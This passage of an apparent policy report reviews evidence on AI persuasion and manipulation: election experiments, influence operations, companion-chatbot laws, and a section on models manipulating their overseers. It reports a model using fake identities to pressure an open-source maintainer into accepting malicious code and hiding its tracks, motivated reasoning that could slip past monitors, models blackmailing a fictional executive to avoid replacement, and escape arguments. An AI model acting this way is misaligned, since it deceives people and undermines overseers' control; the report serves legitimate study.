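| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
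| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores then rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

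The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply.

False claims could also persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. A rule that relies on users to notice deception would therefore fail against a model like this.

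In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. The result still matters because it measures an action, and a change of opinion doesn't always lead to action. Experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that these effects can be unrelated to the effects on attitudes. A developer that measures only opinions could therefore fail to notice that a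 model is good at getting people to act.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments to rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate test found no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months.

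The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research on AI persuasion, covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. It also lists recent cases of misuse, with the caveat that they do not show how effective AI influence might be.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Simon draws on an earlier AISI study, published in *Science* in 2025, that tested why some models persuade better than others. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

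| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

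Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, made more difference to persuasiveness than model size. A small open model with 8 billion parameters moved opinion by about 6 points on its own and by about 9 when a second model chose its replies. With the second model, it was at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o (August 2024 version).

This result reveals a gap in laws that regulate models by size. A propaganda group could download a small model and tune it to persuade, and neither the EU's computing threshold nor California's would cover that model. The EU Code also treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, and the result weakens the claim that manipulation meets that condition. The claim still has some support, because larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers held post-training constant.

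Personalisation added less than one point with every method the study tested. The EU Code's definition names personalised targeting as a means of manipulation, but these results suggest it matters less than many people feared. However, the models received only demographic details, political leanings and a short statement of the person's views. A companion chatbot may have details of someone's marriage, debts and bereavements, and the study did not test how persuasive a model could be with that information.

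The most persuasive settings also tended to make models less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims, since explicitly telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings could move opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

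Whether a model can lie matters more when the truth supports only one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Models told to use only accurate information were far less effective at promoting conspiracies, presumably because little accurate information supports them. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. The promotion also had little influence on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, so the people it convinced might not have spread the theory much further.

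Most of these studies concern policies or theories about which people often have no firm opinion, but voters usually feel more strongly about candidates. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. Simon reports that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements, again mainly through facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the effects at several times those of typical political advertisements. The comparison favours the chatbot because its participants had agreed to a conversation, while most people who see an advertisement haven't agreed to watch it.

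### Why earlier studies disagreed

As recently as 2025, one could reasonably believe that AI persuaded no better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero.

The results behind that average varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In the *Science* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, which means many of the older experiments tested AI in its less persuasive format.

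Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, the format and the topic together explained about 82% of the variation between studies. They warn that with so few results, their statistical model may have fitted noise. One sign of this is that GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 after they adjusted for format and topic. The later experiments are better evidence because they directly compare newer models and different formats.

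### A trial of agents with hidden aims

The experiments on political opinions mostly measure persuasion, but Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested manipulation on 233 people. Participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful option might be buying a product designed to make the buyer dependent on it, or responding to a personal conflict by blaming oneself.

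Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. One agent tried to help, and another had a hidden aim of steering participants towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents and roughly a third with the helpful one (the paper gives both 28% and 36%). The tactics did not clearly change how often people switched. Google DeepMind's larger study likewise found that explicit instructions to manipulate usually added little.

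Most participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

The trial had only about 40 people for each combination of agent and topic, and nobody could lose real money. People may be more careful with their own savings. But Sabour and colleagues, for good ethical reasons, screened out people whose health conditions might have made them vulnerable, and a manipulative chatbot may harm those people most.

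*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Gausen, 2025), describes studies of companion chatbots in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. People became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking. This evidence fits the widower's situation better than any test of political opinions, though attachment alone doesn't show that a model can get him to do something harmful.

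### Why laboratory effects may not reach voters

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who will do so voluntarily, and those people may already agree with the campaign. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving, but the cost is still far from the near zero that OpenAI imagined in 2023.

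A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention, which might let it avoid this problem. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

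The open conversation had an effect equivalent to changing 21 in 100 people's answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with about one in 100 for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

This is the strongest field evidence so far, but it covers only one policy and one cautious method. Many users may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which would give it few chances to persuade them. A chatbot that raised the subject itself would have more chances, but users would be more likely to notice.

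The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that influence builds steadily over many exchanges, an idea that is one reason the EU Code emphasises long interactions. So does *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), in which a Claude model was better than paid human persuaders at steering people towards both right and wrong quiz answers, but its influence declined over repeated interactions while the humans' influence did not.

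Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 used AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, but 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

### From opinion shifts to votes

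A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. It multiplies the points of attitude change by the share of voters who have the conversation and by the share of the effect that lasts until polling day. All the inputs are illustrative, though most come from the studies above.

| Illustrative input | A campaign texts voters | A popular chatbot argues openly | A popular chatbot argues by stealth |
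|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change among those reached | 10 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| Share of voters reached | 1.7% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average change across all voters | 0.07 points | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Votes changed per million | 680 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

The immediate effect of 10 points and the 40% of it that remains after one month are close to what the *Science* study found. The 1.7% is the midterm campaign's reply rate. The one-point effect comes from Kalla's experiment, and its lasting share is 100% because the figure already covers eight weeks. The 30% is invented.

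Reach makes the largest difference to how many votes change. The texting campaign and the openly persuasive chatbot are equally convincing, but the chatbot reaches more people and so changes almost 18 times as many votes.

The calculation's assumptions favor the persuader. It counts each point of attitude change as one vote gained per hundred people, although someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will probably still vote for the other candidate. It also leaves out the opponent, who can send texts too. If both sides use equally good models and reach equally many people, most of the effect cancels out.

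A small effect can still decide a very close race, though a campaign cannot know in advance which race will be that close. Florida's presidential vote in 2000 was decided by 537 votes out of almost six million, and at 680 per million the texting campaign would have changed about 4,000.

Tadepalli looked for signs of such an effect in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

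This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one, because a polling error of four points would hide every result in the table. The advertisements also differ from the chatbots in the experiments, since a viewer cannot argue with an advertisement. And the polls would already have counted any voters the advertisements had won over earlier in the campaign.

### Influence operations and weak detection

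Covert campaigns run by foreign states are a harder test of the sceptics' case, because their operators are not bound by election rules or a chatbot's terms of service. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

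The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* argues that the main risk may be the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than how persuasive each message is. The early operations had scale and speed, but these were of little help because hardly anyone read the posts.

More recent operations may be different. The AI Security Institute lists reports from the past year of extremist groups using AI to expand their recruitment, and of state-linked groups using it to create false identities and get jobs at Western companies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold conversations with members of the public. The experiments suggest that conversation is the more effective method, and it is harder for outsiders to see than a public post.

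Successful operations may therefore have gone undetected. OpenAI can report only what it catches on its own service, so it would miss a group that runs an open model on its own computers. A low Breakout score shows that a campaign failed to spread, but not whether it changed the minds of the people it reached.

The secret Reddit experiment that California's legislators discussed supports this reply. Linch reports that its AI accounts, one of which posed as a rape victim, ranked at the 98th percentile of persuasiveness among real users of the ChangeMyView forum. The same model, GPT-4o, had ranked at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's laboratory version of the test. So at least once, AI covertly persuaded people in a real forum, and did so better than a developer's test had predicted. But people go to ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for attention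 in the usual way.

Linch still trusts the lack of visible effects more than the experiments, and places current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader. That estimate covers much more than argument, including attracting attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies, so it is compatible with AI beating champion debaters in 14-minute text conversations.

Weak detection can explain why researchers have not found small effects or narrow, well-hidden campaigns, but it is a poor explanation for why they have not found large effects. If some group already had a model that could turn a country against its government, the consequences would be visible even if the group kept the model secret.

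### Which results bear on catastrophic harm

To sway an election, a campaign has to reach many people, and its effect on them has to last until they vote. Kalla's experiment, the midterm reply rate and AISI's follow-up survey are therefore the most relevant evidence on whether AI could manipulate a large population, as the EU Code's definition requires. They suggest that current models could tip a close election but not reliably control one. Tipping an election might meet the Code's definition, but would not by itself meet California's or OpenAI's.

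The fading of persuasive effects is much less reassuring about fraud, because someone who transfers their savings during a conversation has lost them even if they regret it the next day. Sabour's trial and the donation test are therefore more relevant to theft and bad financial decisions than a follow-up survey of political opinions is. Each case is an ordinary harm, and enough of them could add up to a loss of $1 billion, but none of these experiments measured how many strangers would start such a conversation or how much they would risk.

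There is little direct evidence about the Code's other target, high-stakes decision-makers. The participants were mostly online survey workers, and nobody has tested a general or a central banker. In the AISI study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). An official who consults a model every day also already gives it attention, which a campaign has to work to get. If such a person is deciding whether to launch a strike or release a new model, a single conversation could be enough to sway the decision.

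## Manipulating developers and overseers as a route to loss of control

The people in these persuasion studies had no power over the model they were talking to, but an engineer at an AI company may be able to give a model new permissions, change its training or switch it off. Some writers on AI risk think a model that could manipulate a few such engineers would be more dangerous than one that could sway an electorate.

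### Why a few people could matter more than millions

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers control a model because certain people can refuse its requests, correct it or shut it down.
2. Those people rely partly on what the model tells them, in its answers, its reports and the written record of its reasoning.
3. Someone with the authority to lift a technical barrier can lift it for the model, so a model that persuades this person doesn't have to break anything.
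4. Few people have such authority over any one model, so it could escape control by persuading far fewer people than it would need to swing an election.

The number of people the model has to persuade depends on how the developer divides authority. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer wrongly approves one in a hundred manipulative requests. A model that makes 500 of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved. If two engineers must approve each request and they make mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 5%. But colleagues seldom make mistakes independently. The second engineer may trust the first, and an argument that fooled one may well fool the other.

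The argument also assumes that the model has a reason to get around its overseers. A model trying hard to finish a task may treat a person's refusal as one more obstacle, even if it has no wish for freedom.

### From the AI-box conversations to Linch's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to demonstrate the third step in 2002. Some people had suggested that developers could keep a dangerous AI in sealed hardware and communicate with it only by text until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk its way out, because "humans are not secure".

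To show this, Yudkowsky played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were confident they would never release it. Each conversation lasted at least two hours. The volunteer could win by refusing until the time ran out, and Yudkowsky was not allowed to offer real-world rewards. His first two opponents both let him out. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

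Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody else can check what persuaded the volunteers. The volunteers also knew that letting him out would harm no one, which may have made it easier to give in. His three wins show that a human can persuade some people who are sure they can't be persuaded, but they are weak evidence of how often an engineer would release a real system.

Few developers now keep their models in anything like Yudkowsky's box. Most connect their models to email, code and the internet, and many people share the gatekeeper's job by reviewing code, granting permissions and reading safety reports.

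Linch (2026) argues that many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover depend on superhuman manipulation. The essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, appeared in December in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best humans at several kinds of influence, for example better than Bill Clinton at politics or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at corporate politics. Such a model would not need to hypnotise anyone or find an irresistible argument.

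Linch's definition of persuasion includes influence that a single conversation would not reveal, such as changing what people think others believe. A general who is told that all the other generals support a coup may join it, which helps make the claim true. Similarly, a manager with doubts about releasing a model might agree to it if the model's summaries of staff opinion made it seem that everyone else had agreed.

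Linch wrote most of the essay before new reports on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. This weakens the claim that persuasion would be part of the earliest routes to takeover, but it doesn't make the remaining overseers any safer from manipulation. If AI systems did most of a company's research, fewer people would be able to refuse them, and those people would rely more on the systems' reports.

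### The fake accounts of July 2026

AISI came across a real example by accident in July 2026, while testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, in ten of 122 runs across seven models, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

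The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One refusal is not enough to estimate how often such pressure would work.

The maintainer was a gatekeeper, but Mythos 5's overseers were the AISI staff running the test, and the model did not persuade them to do anything. Their security team noticed unusual data transfers, and they stopped every run within an hour. The incident therefore supports the claim that a model may try to get past a person who stands in its way, but not that it can persuade its own overseers to give up control.

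AISI had not told the model to deceive anyone, and believes the model did so to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as having no permitted solution. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the model was also deceptive in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was real, since it had described the people it targeted as "personas". To investigate this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although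 it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. All the bad reasons they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They caution that much of their evidence comes from what the model wrote about itself, which is hard to verify.

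This kind of reasoning can mislead overseers even if the model has no plan to deceive them. Developers use monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the newer Claude models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The newer Claude models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test for misalignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used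 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains their lower rate.

Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour.

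These conditions are a good reason not to expect a publicly released product to behave the same way. They are less reassuring about overseers, because overseers include the people who test the most capable models, and those tests have commonly been run with safeguards turned off.

### Threats against a fictional executive

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email found emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from several other developers did so in about 80% or more.

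The models' intentions were clearer here than in the AISI incident, because many of them wrote out their reasons for the threat before making it. No one can judge whether the threats would have worked, because the executive did not exist. A real executive might have given in, called the police or switched the model off sooner.

The scenario was also unrealistic. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and it reported seeing no such behaviour in real use. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It made the threat in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The difference might mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks the consequences are real, though what it wrote may not have matched what it believed.

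Blackmail is crude, and Linch's definition of persuasion excludes unskilled coercion. But blackmail fits the argument about overseers well enough, because the model did not need to defeat any technical barrier if it could frighten the person in charge of replacing it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also put pressure on a developer on a model's behalf, whether or not the model tries to make them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested and organised under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described the older model as a friend or companion. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. Altman said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people depended on in their work, and that some users seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technologies.

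There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to protect itself. The pressure could have come from ordinary product development: users give good ratings to a warm, flattering model, training makes it warmer, and some users become attached to it. OpenAI had already withdrawn one GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and blamed this partly on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. Linch counts such flattery as persuasion even when the model has no strategy, because training has selected a disposition that influences people.

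Unlike the tests, this case involved real users and a real decision. The campaign delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o after users protested is weak evidence that anyone had lost control. Customers also protest when companies discontinue soft drinks and television series, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. It might have refused if it had considered the model dangerous. A more serious case would be a model with a hidden flaw whose users made it hard to withdraw while the company could not yet prove the flaw existed.

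### Where the policies place this route

The EU's Code of Practice can cover the manipulation of overseers under two partly overlapping categories. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers, and its entry on loss of control lists deception among the possible causes.

| What happens | Harmful manipulation under the Code? | Loss of control under the Code? |
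|---|---|---|
| A lobbyist uses a model to sway a minister | Yes | No, because a person is directing the model |
| A model talks a manager out of shutting it down | Yes, if the manager counts as a high-stakes decision-maker | Yes |
| A model sets fake accounts on a volunteer who maintains a small software project | Probably not, because of who the target is | Yes, if the model is acting against its operators' wishes |
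| A model misleads an automated monitor | No, because it manipulates no person | Yes |

Volunteers are hard to place under the manipulation entry because a person with little formal power may still control access to an important system. A model trying to gain access may target such a person instead of a well-protected executive.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts this route under two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which have no thresholds of their own. A separate category covers "sandbagging", in which a model misleads its testers by performing differently in tests than in real use.

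These categories can still have practical consequences. If a model reaches High in any Tracked Category, the framework suggests that OpenAI should require a report on safeguards against misalignment, and that the case for those safeguards should hold up against any ability testers have found in the model to undermine them. OpenAI has since rated several models High. A model that could deceive its overseers might therefore face closer scrutiny under the framework, which attaches no consequence to a model's ability to persuade voters.

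California's SB 53 covers this route mainly through its clause on evading control. The law's duty to report deception would not have covered what Mythos 5 did, because the maintainer was not the model's developer. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers only misuse by people, so a model that manipulates its overseers falls under the company's rules on misalignment.

### Is this loss of control under another name?

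A critic could say that this doesn't justify listing manipulation as a severe risk, because the eventual harm is loss of control, which most lists already include. Breaking into a server and tricking an engineer are two ways to reach the same result, and a list with an entry for every method would soon become unmanageable. Many defences also work against both, such as limiting a model's permissions, requiring a second person to approve risky changes and keeping records that the model cannot edit. The critic could add that the risk of a model manipulating engineers is not a reason to track the persuasion of voters. Someone could therefore accept everything Linch says about takeover and still think that OpenAI was right to drop its persuasion category in 2025.

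Tests of autonomy usually measure whether a model can complete long tasks, conceal its abilities or break out of a restricted computer system. When these tests involve people, another model usually plays them. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded whether models tried to influence a human reviewer in their 100 scenarios. The reviewers were simulated, so the results show how willing the models were to try, but not whether a real reviewer would have given in.

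Persuasion studies do measure effects on real people, but those people have no authority over the model and know little about how it might mislead them. A developer could run both kinds of test without learning whether its model could talk an experienced engineer into granting it access.

The missing test would not be especially hard to run. OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard gave the hypothetical example of models trying to persuade the company's employees to run unsafe code. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails, and a developer could do something similar with employees who had agreed to occasional unannounced tests. A model would ask for a permission that looked important but gave access to nothing, and the developer would count how often people granted it. Granting it would harm nobody, so the test could be realistic and still ethical. It would still miss influence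 that builds up over months of working with a model, and staff who expected tests might be more suspicious than usual.

The AI Security Institute's publications show that one event can easily fit both categories. The institute investigated the July incident as an alignment failure, and in December it cited the same incident in its review of research on how AI influences people.

The critic is right that this route belongs under loss of control. The reply is also right that a loss-of-control assessment is incomplete without tests on people. A developer could add those tests to its existing loss-of-control category without creating a separate one for manipulation. The expanded category would still leave out the minister in the lobbyist's case, who makes important public decisions but has no authority over the model.

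## Handling manipulation through consumer, product and platform law

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it pointed to other controls, such as its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Supporters of that decision can also point to consumer protection, product liability and platform regulation, which apply to chatbots whether or not manipulation is listed as a catastrophic risk. These laws can substitute for listing it only if they apply before a model's release, bind the company that built it, cover political influence and can be used to stop a deployment.

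### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

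During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

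OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

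By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence came from indirect measures or testers' impressions.

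The persuasion category that OpenAI had just dropped would probably not have caught this fault, because its tests did not measure a tendency to agree with users. The episode therefore supports OpenAI's view that ordinary release tests can deal with some manipulation. But OpenAI fixed the problem only after releasing the update. It had relied on a trial that measured whether users liked the model, and the fault arose partly because users like agreement. OpenAI also adopted the new tests voluntarily and could drop them, as it dropped the persuasion category.

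### Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. The table compares New York's rules, which begin with the definitions in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, with California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

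| Element | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | At the start of use each day and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours |
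| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services | A published protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Yearly reports to the state | None | From July 2027, on crisis referrals and protocols |

New York and California also enforce their laws differently. Under New York State Legislature's *Section 1703* (2025), only the attorney general can sue, and can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher.

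California's law probably covers ChatGPT, because it includes any chatbot "capable of" meeting social needs and exempts productivity tools only if they have no other use. OpenAI would have a better argument for exemption in New York, which exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an Assembly analysis, describes SB 243 as meant to address the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots, but the law does not ban manipulation. An earlier version, as the California Legislature summarised it, would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits. Neither provision is in the final law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill, would have let injured people sue and required chatbots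 to respond to signs of financial harm to others. New York's enacted law has neither rule.

If the widower whose chatbot presses him to pay for voice calls lived in New York, state law would require the app to remind him every day that he isn't talking to a human. He already knows this, and the app could still press him to pay by saying that it misses his voice.

Both laws apply to the company that offers the chatbot to users. If a small firm builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, that firm has to comply, not OpenAI. Both laws also forbid running a companion chatbot without a self-harm protocol. A careful firm will therefore write one before launch, but no official has to approve it.

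### Suits by users and states

Character.AI settled *Garcia*, the suit over a 14-year-old user's death, so no jury decided whether its chatbot was a defective product. Dupré reported in October 2026 that the company had declared bankruptcy after facing several suits over the deaths of minors and struggling to earn revenue (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Oregon and other states asked the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*).

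Character.AI then planned to auction its platform and users' private chats on 1 December. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. A buyer who wanted to manipulate these users would have far more information about them than models were given about people in the persuasion experiments.

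OpenAI faces dozens of private suits, including one by the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the newsletter Platformer. A private suit can win compensation for a family, which a developer's safety framework cannot provide, but the family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

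Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. In Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which also names Sam Altman personally, the state alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, weakened users' critical thinking and addicted minors. It relies on several legal theories:

- Deceptive and unfair practices: OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was not, and collected children's data without their parents' consent.
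- Negligence: OpenAI tested ChatGPT inadequately, and Altman pushed GPT-4o out without a sufficient safety review.
- Design defect: ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have chosen a safer design.
- Failure to warn: OpenAI did not tell users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or that teenagers could become addicted to it.
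- Fraudulent misrepresentation: OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default.
- Public nuisance: ChatGPT endangers the health and safety of whole communities.

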